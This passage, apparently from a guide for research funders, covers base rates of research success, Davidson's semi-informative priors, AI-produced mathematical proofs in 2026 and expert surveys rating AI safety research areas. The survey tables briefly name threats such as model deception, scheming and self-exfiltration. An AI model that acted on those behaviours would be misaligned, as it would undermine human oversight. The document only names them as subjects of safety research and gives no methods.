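Drug development is the main exception, because a drug that fails usually leaves a record. A company needs a regulator's permission to test a new drug on people, and public registers list most trials. Chi Heem Wong, Kien Wei Siah and Andrew Lo used over 400,000 trial records from 2000 to 2015, covering more than 21,000 compounds, in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (2019). They counted each combination of a drug and a disease as one programme, and estimated that 13.8% of the programmes that began testing in people ended in approval. For cancer drugs the figure was 3.4%.

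A newer study by the trade association BIO and two data companies, *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors* (2021), covers 2011 to 2020 and gives a success rate of 7.9% overall and 5.3% for cancer. Some of the gap between these figures and Wong, Siah and Lo's probably comes from method. They assumed that a drug found in a late phase of testing had passed the earlier phases, even if the database had no record of them. BIO multiplied together the shares of drugs that passed each phase. Even so, the overall figures differ by less than a factor of two, which is very good agreement for a forecast about research.

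With good records, a funder can also narrow the class of past programmes used for comparison. In BIO's data, 52% of drugs pass the first phase of clinical trials, 29% pass the second and 58% pass the third, and regulators approve 91% of the applications that follow. A drug that has just passed the second phase therefore has about a 52% chance of approval, compared with 7.9% for a drug entering the first. A narrower class resembles the case more closely but contains fewer past programmes, so if the class is narrowed too far, its success rate mostly reflects chance.

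Leaving out failures can greatly inflate an estimated success rate. Suppose that ten scientific fields each reached an ambitious goal after 75 years of work. That is ten successes in 750 years, or one every 75 years. Suppose also that 30 other fields worked for 75 years on equally ambitious goals and didn't reach them. The true rate is then ten successes in 3,000 years, or one every 300 years, and someone who studied only the successes would overestimate it by a factor of four.

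A funder should therefore write the rule for which past projects belong in the class before looking at how any of them turned out. The class could be "attempts to prove a guarantee about a widely used algorithm", but not "breakthroughs in computer science", because a project gets into that class only by succeeding.

### Five famous programmes

When people argue about a large research programme, they tend to reach for famous cases like these.

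| Programme | Target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| US war on cancer, from 1971 | Conquer cancer, which campaigners hoped to do by 1976 | No general cure. The death rate, adjusted for age, rose until 1991 and then fell by about a third over three decades |
| Controlled fusion, from the 1950s | Electricity from fusion. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted a method within 20 years | In 2022 a US laboratory first got more energy from a fusion reaction than its lasers had delivered to the target, though far less than the lasers drew from the grid |
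| Japan's Fifth Generation project, 1982–1992 | Computers that reason from stored knowledge and understand ordinary language | Working prototypes of parallel computers, with little commercial use |
| Human Genome Project, 1990–2003 | Sequence the human genome in 15 years for about $3 billion | Finished two years early and within budget, covering about 92% of the genome |
| EU's Human Brain Project, 2013–2023 | Simulate a human brain within ten years | No such simulation, but brain atlases and shared computing tools |

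Only the Human Genome Project met its target on time. A plausible reason is that biologists could already sequence DNA in 1990, so they needed only to do it faster and more cheaply, and they could measure progress by counting the letters sequenced. In 1971, nobody had a general method for curing cancer at any price. However, this explanation is based on only one success.

However, one in five is not a base rate, because people remember programmes that triumphed or failed expensively and forget the ones that ended quietly. The rate also depends on which cases are chosen. Adding the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon landings makes it three out of seven, or 43%. Adding only the nuclear-powered aircraft that the US government abandoned in 1961 instead makes it one out of six, or 17%.

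The grades also depend on how the targets are worded. The war on cancer failed if its goal was a cure by 1976, but it looks fairly successful if the goal was to cut the death rate by a third within 50 years (though the decline of smoking deserves much of the credit). A goal of achieving fusion with no deadline can never be missed. We can't get a new programme's probability of success from the five cases, but they can suggest what to ask about it, such as whether a working method already exists.

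### Laplace's rule

The theorem about neural networks has its own track record of 20 years of failed proof attempts. Dividing successes by attempts gives a probability of zero, which can't be right for a theorem that may still be provable.

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace dealt with a mirror image of this problem. Someone knows nothing about the universe except that the sun has risen on every one of N days. How likely is it to rise tomorrow? Laplace assumed that each day is a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and that before any evidence comes in, every value of that chance between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. It follows that after n trials with s successes

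chance that the next trial succeeds = (s + 1) ÷ (n + 2).

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) offers a simple way to remember this, which is to count one imaginary success and one imaginary failure before the real trials, because both outcomes are possible.

After 20 failed years, the chance that mathematicians prove the theorem next year is 1/22. The chance that they fail in all of the next five years is 21/22 × 22/23 × 23/24 × 24/25 × 25/26 = 21/26, so the chance that they prove it within five years is 5/26, or about 19%.

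That estimate is suspiciously high because the rule starts from odds that are implausible for ambitious research. Before anyone had done any work, it gave a 50% chance of a proof in the first year and a 91% chance within ten. The odds also depend on the length of each trial. If each month is a trial instead of each year, the chance of success in the first ten years rises to 99%.

### Davidson's four inputs

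Tom Davidson (2021), in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, set out to repair the rule. Davidson wrote the report for the funder now called Coefficient Giving, which wanted to know when artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive. By AGI he meant computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human and no more expensively. Laplace's rule, with AI research starting in 1956, gave a 20% chance by 2036. Davidson thought this was inflated for the same reason as above, and replaced the rule's hidden assumptions with four inputs that the user has to choose:

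- **First-trial probability**, the chance of success on the very first trial. Laplace's value is 1/2.
- **Virtual successes**, the number of imaginary successes counted before the real trials begin. Laplace's value is 1. A higher number means more confidence in the first-trial probability, so that failures change it more slowly.
- **Start date**, when serious attempts began. Failures before it count for nothing.
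- **Definition of a trial**, for example a year of work or a given increase in effort.

If the first-trial probability is f and there are v virtual successes, then after n failures

chance that the next trial succeeds = 1 ÷ (1/f + n/v).

The first term represents how hard the problem looked at the outset, and the second how long people have failed at it. When f is small, the first term is large and a few decades of failure hardly change the estimate. With one virtual success, the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is m ÷ (1/f + n + m − 1). Counting from the first trial, the chance of success reaches 50% after 1/f − 1 trials. A first-trial probability of 1/100 therefore implies an even chance that the work will take more than 99 years.

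To choose v, Davidson asked what size of update seemed reasonable. Suppose that f is 1/100 and 50 years pass without success. With a tenth of a virtual success, the chance for the next year falls to 1/600, which he thought far too large a drop. Fifty years of failure are not very surprising when the annual chance is 1%. With ten virtual successes, the chance falls only to 1/105 after 50 years and 1/110 after a century, which he thought too small a drop. One virtual success gives 1/150 after 50 years. He preferred values of v between a half and one.

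The first-trial probability, f, matters most and has to be estimated from history. If a share q of some class succeeded within m years, and we assume one virtual success, then 1/f = m/q − m + 1. In an example with made-up data, Davidson supposed that people solve 25% of hard computer science problems within 20 years, which gives f = 1/61.

For AGI he used four reference classes.

| Reference class | Chance of success in the first year | How informative he found it |
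|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3000. Conservative estimate 1/300, optimistic estimate 1/50 | Most |
| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on stricter assumptions | Weakly |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

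For ambitious technologies, Davidson listed 11 successes, which had taken a median of 75 years. That median alone would put f at about 1/76. He chose a conservative 1/300, which implies a 25% chance of success within a century, partly because the list includes no failures. He had to judge how much to allow for them, since no one had counted the fields that failed.

Davidson supposed that scientific fields in 2020 were trying to build about ten transformative technologies. If each had a high chance of success, the method would predict several revolutions every decade. History has not been like that, which is a reason to assign lower chances. AGI is also only one possible transformative technology, so its chance of arriving in a given year can't be higher than the chance that at least one such technology arrives.

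Davidson settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his best single figure, and called all his arguments for it fairly weak. Reviewers suggested other reference classes, including hard business problems and ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead into gold. Someone who classed AGI with alchemy would have reached a much lower number, and could not have used the mathematics to check whether that class was the right one.

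When each year counted as one trial, Davidson's central inputs gave a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. Averaging this with the results from other definitions of a trial gave 8%, and other inputs he found plausible gave anything from 1% to 18%. Davidson asked what someone isolated since 1956 should believe if they had heard only how much effort was going into AI and that AGI had not arrived. He deliberately ignored what AI systems could do. This was a defensible starting point in 2021, but forecasters at the end of 2026 have a great deal of evidence about what the systems can do, so his numbers are now of historical interest.

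### The theorem after 20 years

Applying the same method to the invented theorem takes a few minutes. The table counts each year as a trial, with one virtual success and 20 failed years. In the last column, the funder also initially sees a 20% chance that the theorem is impossible to prove.

| First-trial probability | Chance next year | Chance within five years | Within five years, if it may be impossible |
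|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 4.5% | 19% | 3.1% |
| 1/100 | 0.8% | 4.0% | 3.1% |
| 1/170 (conjectures) | 0.5% | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| 1/1000 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

The five-year chance varies almost 40-fold between the rows, which differ only in their reference class. Two funders who accept the same formula and the same 20 years of evidence will still disagree about the chance if one groups the theorem with promising young fields and the other groups it with ancient unsolved puzzles.

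The other inputs matter much less. With f at 1/100, using half a virtual success instead of one lowers the five-year chance from 4.0% to 3.4%. Setting the start date 50 years ago lowers it to 3.2%. The start date is a concern only for someone who assigns a very high first-trial probability, because their estimate depends almost entirely on the number of failures since that date.

In the last column, someone who began with Laplace's even odds (the top row) ends up with the same 3.1% as someone who began with f = 1/100. Twenty years of failure should astonish the first person, and the natural explanation is that the theorem can't be proved, so the probability they give to that rises from 20% to 84%. The second person would find the failures unsurprising, so theirs rises only to 23%. Davidson found a similar pattern for AGI, where the highest first-trial probabilities no longer gave the highest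 forecasts, and took this as a reason to avoid them. Allowing for impossibility therefore protects a funder against extreme optimism, but not against excessive pessimism.

### What counts as a trial

Treating each year as a trial assumes that a year has the same chance of success however much anyone spends. Extra money would then make no difference, and every agenda would have a tractability of zero. A success rate per year can estimate feasibility, but a funder deciding whether to add money needs a rate per unit of effort.

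Davidson's preferred unit was a 1% increase in the total years of research ever done on the problem. He derived it from a standard economic model in which the rate of technological progress depends on the number of researchers and the current level of technology. In that model, as long as returns to past progress aren't too strong, each 1% increase in cumulative research raises the level of technology by a fixed percentage. If every 1% rise in the level of technology has the same unknown chance of achieving the goal, then so does every 1% increase in cumulative research. This is similar to the logarithmic returns of the first sift. With Davidson's central inputs, a doubling of total research initially has about a 6% chance of success, not far below the 10% that Kwa assumed for a typical problem.

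Suppose a team of constant size has worked on the theorem for 20 years. Five more years at the same size would add 25% to the total effort, which at 6% per doubling gives a 1.9% chance of success. If a grant doubles the team for those five years, the total grows by 50% and the chance is 3.5%, so the grant adds 1.6 percentage points. Past failure should lower both chances somewhat. In a fast-growing field, many trials fit into one calendar year, which is why Davidson's central estimate for AGI by 2036 rose from 4% with years as trials to 8% with research effort, and to 15% with the computing power used to train AI systems.

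A more serious objection is that research doesn't consist of trials. A laboratory in its tenth year uses what it learned in the first nine, so its chance of success isn't fixed like that of a die roll. Many goals also require several steps in order, which makes success impossible in the first year and more likely later. Some critics conclude that a "first trial" is not a real event and that any probability attached to it is meaningless.

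Davidson accepted that the assumption was false but argued that it did little harm. He simulated projects that had to finish up to ten steps in sequence, and set them to have the same chance of success over the first century as his simple model. The simulated projects had much worse odds in the early decades, but after about 50 years the two models' annual chances of success agreed to within a factor of two. An observer who knows only that the project hasn't finished can't tell whether nine steps remain or one, so after enough time the hidden steps make little difference. On this view, the trials are just a convenient way to produce a reasonable spread of probability over how much work the goal will take.

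I find it hard to see how the reply could work for a new agenda.

The worm instrument probably needs several inventions in sequence, so a rate averaged over a century would overstate its chance in the first five years. The reply suits an old problem like the theorem better, and even 20 years is at the short end. The reply also assumes that nobody can see how far the work has got. If the neuroscientists can already record a third of the worm's neurons and the share rises steadily each year, the funder should extrapolate from that trend instead of using the base rate. Davidson advised against using his method where people can measure progress towards the goal or would see clear signs well before success.

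### How long conjectures stay open

Davidson's class of mathematical conjectures is the most relevant to the theorem, though it is the one he trusted least for AGI. Its figure of 1/170 comes from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. Asya Bergal explains in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* that the group collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014, recorded when each was posed and when, if ever, it was resolved, and updated the list in 2020.

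Many of the conjectures were still open, and dropping them would have repeated the mistake of counting only successes. AI Impacts used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method from medical statistics, which counts each open conjecture up to its present age. In an example with four conjectures, mathematicians solved one after 10 years and another after 50, and two are still open at ages 20 and 100. At 10 years, one of the four is solved, so three-quarters remain open. By 50 years, the conjecture that is only 20 years old has left the count, and one of the remaining two is solved. The estimated share still open after 50 years is therefore 3/4 × 1/2, or 37.5%. Someone who looked only at the two solved conjectures would conclude that none stay open longer than 50 years.

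The resulting curve fits an exponential decline with a half-life of 117 years, so an open conjecture has about a 0.6% chance of being resolved in any given year, however long it has been open. Twenty years of failure would then be no reason for pessimism about the theorem, and its chance over the next five years would be 2.9%, close to the 2.6% from Davidson's formula.

Bergal warns that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it, which would make the rate look too high. They may also remember conjectures because they were exceptionally hard, which would make it look too low. Recent solutions are probably easier to remember, and the curve has few data points at its far end. Nobody knows the net effect of these errors. The class also leaves out all the minor conjectures that people quickly settled or forgot.

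### The proofs of 2026

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the solution of each of seven famous problems, the Millennium Prize Problems. At a base rate of 0.6% a year for each problem, mathematicians should have solved about one of them by the end of 2025. They had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture, which is consistent with the base rate but only weak evidence for it.

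Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reported that OpenAI released a solution to one of the six remaining Millennium Prize Problems on 8 September 2026. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the question was whether a smooth flow always stays smooth. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), its AI system proved that it does not, because a fluid that starts at rest can reach unlimited speed in a finite time under a smooth force. The proof came with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

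On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean. He had worked on it with the company's AI model Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after their members confirmed that the code compiles, that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and that several independent checking programs accept it. Williams (2026) notes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that on the day Alpöge announced the proof, he and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's.

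If each of six problems has an independent 0.6% chance of being solved in a year, the chance that at least two are solved in the same year is 0.05%, or about 1 in 2,000. Either 2026 was a freak year or the rate had changed. Suppose that in January a funder was 99% sure that the old rate still held and gave a 1% chance to the idea that AI had raised it to 20% a year. At 20%, the chance of two or more solutions in a year is 34%. By December, after at least two solutions, the funder should be about 87% confident that the rate has risen. A different rival hypothesis would give a different figure, but any reasonable one would become much more probable. Few people had given enough weight to the possibility of a higher rate. According to a comment quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), forecasters still expected the Riemann proof in 2035 a week before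 it came.

The half-life of 117 years reflected what people could do with pens, blackboards and ordinary computers. In the group that solved Navier–Stokes, OpenAI ran on the order of 10,000 AI agents at once, and they had the answer about 88 hours after the first agents started. If all 10,000 had worked throughout, that would be 880,000 hours, or about 440 years of full-time work. An hour of an agent's work is not equivalent to an hour of a mathematician's, so the comparison is crude, but it shows that calendar years can be a very poor measure of effort.

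More effort explains only part of the change, because the workers had changed too. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but had made progress on a related problem. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* judged that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week earlier. The proof came three months later. Similarly, OpenAI had begun training the model behind its Navier–Stokes result only on 28 August. A failure is evidence about the tools available at the time, so it quickly becomes less useful for estimating the chance of success when tools are improving this fast.

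Users of Davidson's framework can account for such a break by moving the start date. For the theorem, the funder might decide that 20 years of work without capable AI no longer counts and start counting from 2026. But at a first-trial probability of 1/100, this raises the chance of success within five years only from 4.0% to 4.8%. The estimate stays low mostly because of the first-trial probability, which was also based on the old conditions. If the funder thinks the new tools give mathematicians a 1 in 5 chance in the first year, the five-year chance is 56%. The funder therefore needs a new success rate, based on attempts people have made with the new tools.

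Records of how often past programmes succeeded barely exist yet. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a Quanta report that OpenAI released 377 mathematical results in October, most of them from a single prompt. That count gives no success rate without the number of problems the models failed to solve. OpenAI's September effort is more useful. The company set its agents on all six open Millennium problems and solved one within a week. The sample is tiny, and the other five problems didn't get a full attempt, because the company moved agents from them to Navier–Stokes once that looked promising. But OpenAI chose the problems before it knew which would be solved, so the sample is a better reference class than any list of successes.

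The funder should also be careful about which agendas to move into the new class. The Riemann hypothesis had an exact statement that experts had vetted long before the proof, so a computer could check whether the proof established it. The group that wants a theorem about neural networks may first have to work out what the theorem should state, and they can't use a proof checker to find out whether the guarantee is worth having. The neuroscientists still have to build their instrument and test it on living worms. A funder who raised all three agendas' chances because of what happened in mathematics would be relying on a reference class of two famous successes.

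## Asking experts to rate research areas

For most research agendas, nobody has a list of comparable past attempts, and in mathematics the old success rates went out of date within a year. A funder can also ask the people who follow the work now. Expert elicitation is a structured way to collect and combine their judgments. It takes more effort than calling a few trusted advisers, but it leaves a record of who answered, what they were asked and how much they disagreed.

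### From choosing a panel to reporting the spread

The funder begins by choosing a panel. For the three invented agendas, the panel would need neuroscientists, mathematicians and people who test AI systems, because hardly anyone knows all three fields. It should also include some people from neighbouring fields who don't stand to receive any of the money.

Next, the organisers specify a sum of money, a period and a result in each question. If they ask only whether more money would help with the theorem, one mathematician may picture a $1 million grant and another a national institute.

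The panel members then answer separately, before any discussion. If a famous neuroscientist speaks first and nine colleagues defer, their ten answers give the funder little more information than one would.

After that, the experts can share their reasons and revise their ratings. The best-known way to do this is the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed in the 1950s. The organisers collect anonymous answers, send everyone a summary of the answers and reasons, and invite them to answer again. This helps most when one person knows something the others don't. Suppose four neuroscientists think the worm instrument is a good bet, and a fifth points out that the dye it relies on kills neurons within minutes. The four would then have good reason to change their minds, and may well do so.

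But people also move their ratings towards their colleagues' without learning anything. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) notes that grant reviewers tend to bring their scores closer to their peers' after a discussion, and that they change their scores more when lowering them than when raising them. Anonymity makes it easier to contradict a well-known expert, though people may still shift towards the majority view. Organisers should therefore keep the first-round answers and ask for a reason for every change.

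A survey of experts can aim to find disagreement rather than agreement. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) describes a "policy Delphi" with 29 European AI experts, which used its first round to look for the issues they disagreed on most. A funder choosing between agendas could use the same approach to find out exactly where their supporters disagree.

Finally, the organisers combine the answers and report the spread, because an average of 3 out of 5 can mean that everyone gave a 3, or that half the panel gave a 5 and the other half a 1. The kind of disagreement matters too. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts, concluded that their disagreement about who is responsible for AI risks was largely about values, so more data would not settle it. Other disagreements, such as those over dangerous abilities in AI systems, were harder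 to interpret because the experts had no historical base rates.

The experts in that study judged how severe the risks were, who was vulnerable and who was responsible, but not how well anyone could reduce the risks. A funder can't turn their ranking of dangers into a ranking of research without separate judgments of tractability.

### Mean, median and Cooke's weights

Suppose three experts estimate what share of the worm's neurons the instrument will record after five years. Expert A says 20%, B says 30% and C says 85%. The mean is 45%, which matches none of their estimates, and the median is 30%. Using the median keeps one wild answer from skewing the result, but it also discards information if C alone has seen the latest prototype.

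The mathematician Roger Cooke devised the classical model, a method for finding out whose answers deserve more weight. As *Expert Elicitation* explains, the experts answer the real questions along with calibration questions, which come from their own field and whose true answers the organisers already know. For each question, an expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time.

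Each expert then gets two scores, which Hanea and Nane call statistical accuracy and information in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*. The accuracy score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. The information score rewards narrow ranges, so an expert who answers "between 0 and 100%" every time scores poorly on it. The organisers multiply the two scores to get each expert's weight, then scale the weights to add up to 100%.

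| Expert | Estimate | True answers inside the 90% ranges | Accuracy | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 10 of 10 | 0.55 | 1.0 | 57% |
| B | 30% | 8 of 10 | 0.83 | 0.5 | 43% |
| C | 85% | 4 of 10 | 0.002 | 1.8 | under 1% |

(The accuracy scores assume that the true answers fell evenly above and below each expert's middle estimates. The information scores are made up.)

C's narrow ranges missed six of the ten answers, so C gets almost no weight and the weighted average is about 25%. The full method blends the experts' whole ranges, not just their middle estimates, but the effect is similar. C could still be right about the worm, because the funder has only ten test answers, and they are informative only if the test questions resemble the real one.

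Weighting experts by performance has usually beaten equal weighting in professional studies, though Hanea and Nane call the method "fairly demanding". A more basic limitation is that it only works for questions with a measurable answer, like the one about neurons. Nobody will ever discover that an area's importance was really 4 out of 5, so there is no way to test who rates research areas well.

### Fifty-three experts and 105 areas

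O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked specialists to rate technical research on making AI reliable and secure. They drew up a list of 105 areas in 20 categories from the literature and revised it after talking to about 15 experts. They then invited 515 researchers, many of them first authors of papers the team had picked as examples of work in each area. Fifty-three of them rated at least one area between December 2024 and March 2025.

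Respondents chose the categories they knew, read a short description of each area in those categories, and rated their agreement with two statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

- **Importance:** solving the area's core challenges and putting the solutions into practice would "significantly reduce the risk of severe harm" from AI. Severe harm means more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion of economic damage.
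- **Tractability:** an additional targeted investment of about $10 million over the next two years would bring "significant, measurable advancements" on the area's underlying challenges.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the average importance by the average tractability and called the product "promise", with a maximum of 25. They dropped 29 areas that had fewer than three ratings on either question, which left 76. These came out on top:

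| Area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which new abilities appear as AI models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Monitoring AI agents built on language models | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
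| Tests for hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

The invented AI tests would fit in well here, unlike the invented theorem. The area on the list most similar to the theorem is probably the formal verification of AI systems, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a safety specification. It ranked 54th, with a promise score of 11.80.

The summary of the survey also singles out eight areas as highly important but not tractable with $10 million over two years, and describes all of them as either security engineering or work on understanding models. The full results list nine. The ninth, a training method called iterated distillation and amplification, fits neither description. The other eight are:

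| Area | Importance | Tractability |
|---|---|---|
| Access control and hardened interfaces | 4.75 | 2.75 |
| Secure supply chains and software development | 4.57 | 3.00 |
| How language models reason, and the limits of their reasoning | 5.00 | 3.50 |
| Preventing a model from copying itself to outside computers | 4.00 | 2.75 |
| Protecting a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and their keys | 4.50 | 3.25 |
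| Confidential computing and isolated environments | 4.57 | 3.43 |
| Detecting modified models or poisoned data | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| Getting a model to reveal what it knows | 4.25 | 3.25 |

"Not tractable" is too strong a label for the eight areas, since only two averaged below the neutral rating of 3. Research on how language models reason also ranked 12th for promise, so it appears on both the list of promising areas and the list of hard ones.

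O'Brien and colleagues suggest that these areas need larger programmes lasting several years. They may be right, but the survey can't show it, because it didn't ask what $100 million would do. Someone who doubts that $10 million would help may think that the sum is too small or that nobody knows how to start.

### Testing the ranking

Six of the top ten areas had only three or four raters on each question. The top area ranked first because three people each rated its importance 5. A fourth person rated only its tractability. If that person had also rated its importance 3, the area would have tied for fourth. The second-place area would have fallen to fifth if one of its three raters had rated its importance one point lower.

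Changes of this size are plausible. *Silicon Reviewers* (Renganathan, Mumtaz and Nagaraj) puts agreement between peer reviewers at about 0.17, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Funders have much better reason to rely on the tractability rating for the sixth area, finding hidden abilities in AI models, than on the rating for any of the top three. Sixteen people rated it, and the published average and variance are possible only if twelve gave it a 4 and four gave it a 5.

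Averages can also hide disagreement. Twelve specialists rated the tractability of AI architectures designed to allow proofs of safety. Their average rating was 3.33, a little above neutral, but the variance was 2.97, the highest in the survey. Five 5s, one 4, two 3s, one 2 and three 1s, for example, would give these figures. Some apparently thought $10 million would do a great deal and others thought it would do nothing. The funder should find out why they disagreed before considering the average.

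Since people rated only the areas they knew, each category had its own panel. This kept out uninformed guesses but left no common standard for comparing categories. If security engineers rate more strictly than people who test AI systems, security will look worse even if it is an equally good investment. Comparisons within a category are safer. For example, the seven areas of hardware security each had almost the same number of raters, probably the same seven people, who preferred confidential computing to special chips for encrypted data.

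The two definitions also differ in scope, since importance is about solving a whole area and tractability is about making a significant advance in it. An area can therefore get top marks for both if solving all of it would prevent disasters and $10 million would visibly solve 1% of it. The first sift has the same flaw when a problem's boundaries change between steps. The tractability question also specifies a fixed sum, so it already accounts for neglectedness, and a funder shouldn't multiply promise by neglectedness as well.

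The ratings also measure how strongly experts agree with a statement, not how much benefit or progress they expect. A research area that would cut the risk of severe harm by a tenth and one that would cut it by half could both get a 5, if the rater is sure that each reduction is significant. The official ranking multiplies the ratings, which treats a 4 as twice a 2, but nothing in the survey supports that. If we instead assume, just as arbitrarily, that each extra point of importance means ten times the benefit and each extra point of tractability means twice the progress, the published averages move access control from 44th place to 14th.

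The two-year window disadvantages slow agendas. Mathematicians might need eight years to find the right statement of a theorem before making rapid progress, and an honest rater would have to give them a low score. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge this, and say they chose the sum and the period to suit funders who have to decide soon. Asking about several sums and periods would distinguish areas that are slow or expensive from those that are stuck, but it would make the questionnaire longer.

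O'Brien and colleagues also misdescribe their published list of the 15 most promising areas. They say that every area on it averaged at least 4 on both questions, but two averaged below 4 on tractability. Two other areas averaged at least 4 on both questions but are missing from the list because they ranked 16th and 19th by promise.

O'Brien and colleagues ask readers to treat the results as directional and as one piece of evidence among many. They warn that the sample was small, that coverage was uneven, and that respondents suggested 16 research directions missing from the list. They add that new problems had already emerged by the time they published. The ratings of formal verification also predate the AI-written proofs of 2026, which may have changed what $10 million would buy.

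The survey is still useful because without one, a funder would probably rely on the most visible laboratories and its own acquaintances, whose biases nobody records. Anyone can inspect the survey's definitions, number of raters and variances, and recalculate the ranking. Some of the patterns also draw on many more people than any single score does. Nine of the top 15 areas concern evaluating, detecting or monitoring harms, and the four of these with roughly nine or more raters show little disagreement. The survey is most useful as a shortlist of areas to investigate, and the exact order should count for very little.

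Of the 53 respondents, 52 found at least one area both important and tractable. O'Brien and colleagues take this as a strong signal, but it deserves less weight because they had invited people who worked in these areas and asked them about their own specialities. The result resembles the reports Alvin Weinberg knew from the 1960s, which described every field as having superb promise.

### Should specialists judge their own field?

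Specialists know which methods have failed and what rival groups are trying, but they may also want money for their field, or may have joined it because they already thought it important. O'Brien and colleagues couldn't check for this bias because the survey was anonymous. They hoped that asking everyone about their own speciality would spread the bias evenly across fields. If everyone inflated their field's ratings by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same, but there is no reason to expect that. Not all respondents rated their own field highly. The three who rated research on how neural networks settle on their solutions gave it an average importance of 2.00.

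Grant review offers better evidence. In *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions*, Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj (2024) studied 5,769 proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large Danish funder of medical research. They measured how closely each reviewer's publications matched the text of each proposal, and counted the closest quarter of matches as expert reviews. They then compared the reviewers' scores with what the funded projects produced.

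Only the experts' scores clearly predicted results. When an expert ranked a proposal lower by one-fifth of the list, the project went on to get 63% fewer citations, after correcting for which proposals won funding. Reviewers who had published in *Science* or *Nature* didn't predict results better, though they may have had slightly more influence over the decision.

However, the experts were more accurate than other reviewers when they gave poor scores and less accurate when they gave the best scores. Franzoni and colleagues could not tell whether the experts overestimated the importance of their own area, favoured ideas that confirmed their expectations, or were deliberately promoting their field. Adding more experts might not help, because averaging their scores doesn't remove a bias they all share.

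Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, reviews an experiment in which he and his colleagues randomly assigned reviewers to proposals in a competition for early-stage medical research and hid the authors' names. The reviewers closest to a proposal's subject scored it almost a point lower than the most distant ones. This is a large difference, since the scores for a single proposal typically varied by 1.7 points. Boudreau and his colleagues think close specialists notice more flaws.

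At the Novo Nordisk Foundation, by contrast, experts gave slightly higher scores than other reviewers on average. The foundation's staff chose reviewers partly for their expertise, so experts may have seen different kinds of proposals. Whatever the reason for the difference, a funder can't correct specialists' scores with one standard adjustment. The experiment is better evidence about how specialists score, because it assigned proposals to reviewers at random, but it can't show whose scores were right. The Novo Nordisk data at least include what happened to the projects afterwards, though only as counts of publications, citations and public attention.

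Franzoni has since designed a trial that combines the two approaches, registered as *Causal Impact of Content-Aligned Expertise on Grant Peer-Review Predictive Performance* (Franzoni, 2025). Each reviewer has at least one proposal close to their own work and one further away, and is randomly assigned to assess one kind or the other. The reviewers predict the project's publications, citations and other results, and the researchers compare the predictions with what happened. They planned for at least 490 observations. Franzoni and Stanaj (2026), in *Causal impact of content expertise on predictions of biomedical research outcomes*, said the trial would run until mid-March 2026. They do not appear to have published results yet.

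Generalists are an alternative to specialists. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) covers the whole field, and its writers say that they are not specialists in almost any of it and spent only about two hours on each entry. For many agendas, they recorded how the work is supposed to help, who criticizes it, who funds it and roughly how many people work on it. They also tracked work that hadn't succeeded. They say they mostly captured work that is already easy to write a paper about. A promising but half-formed idea would therefore fare badly.

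Two hours may be enough to establish who is working on the problem and what they have tried, but not to judge whether a proof strategy will work. The same people can prepare such a summary for every agenda. It would be sensible for generalists to do this, specialists to judge tractability, and a broader panel to judge importance, as Weinberg's scheme requires. The Novo Nordisk evidence suggests that a specialist who says a plan won't work deserves a careful hearing, and that one who gives it top marks should have to explain what could go wrong.

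### Putting areas on the same scale

Organisers can correct for strict and generous raters if some people rate more than one area. Suppose Ana gives the theorem 4 and the AI tests 5, while Ben gives the tests 3 and the worm instrument 3. The theorem and the tests each average 4, and the instrument averages 3. But Ben rated the tests, the only area they both rated, two points lower than Ana did. Adding two points to each of his ratings raises the tests and the instrument to 5 and leaves the theorem at 4, so the instrument moves from last place to joint first.

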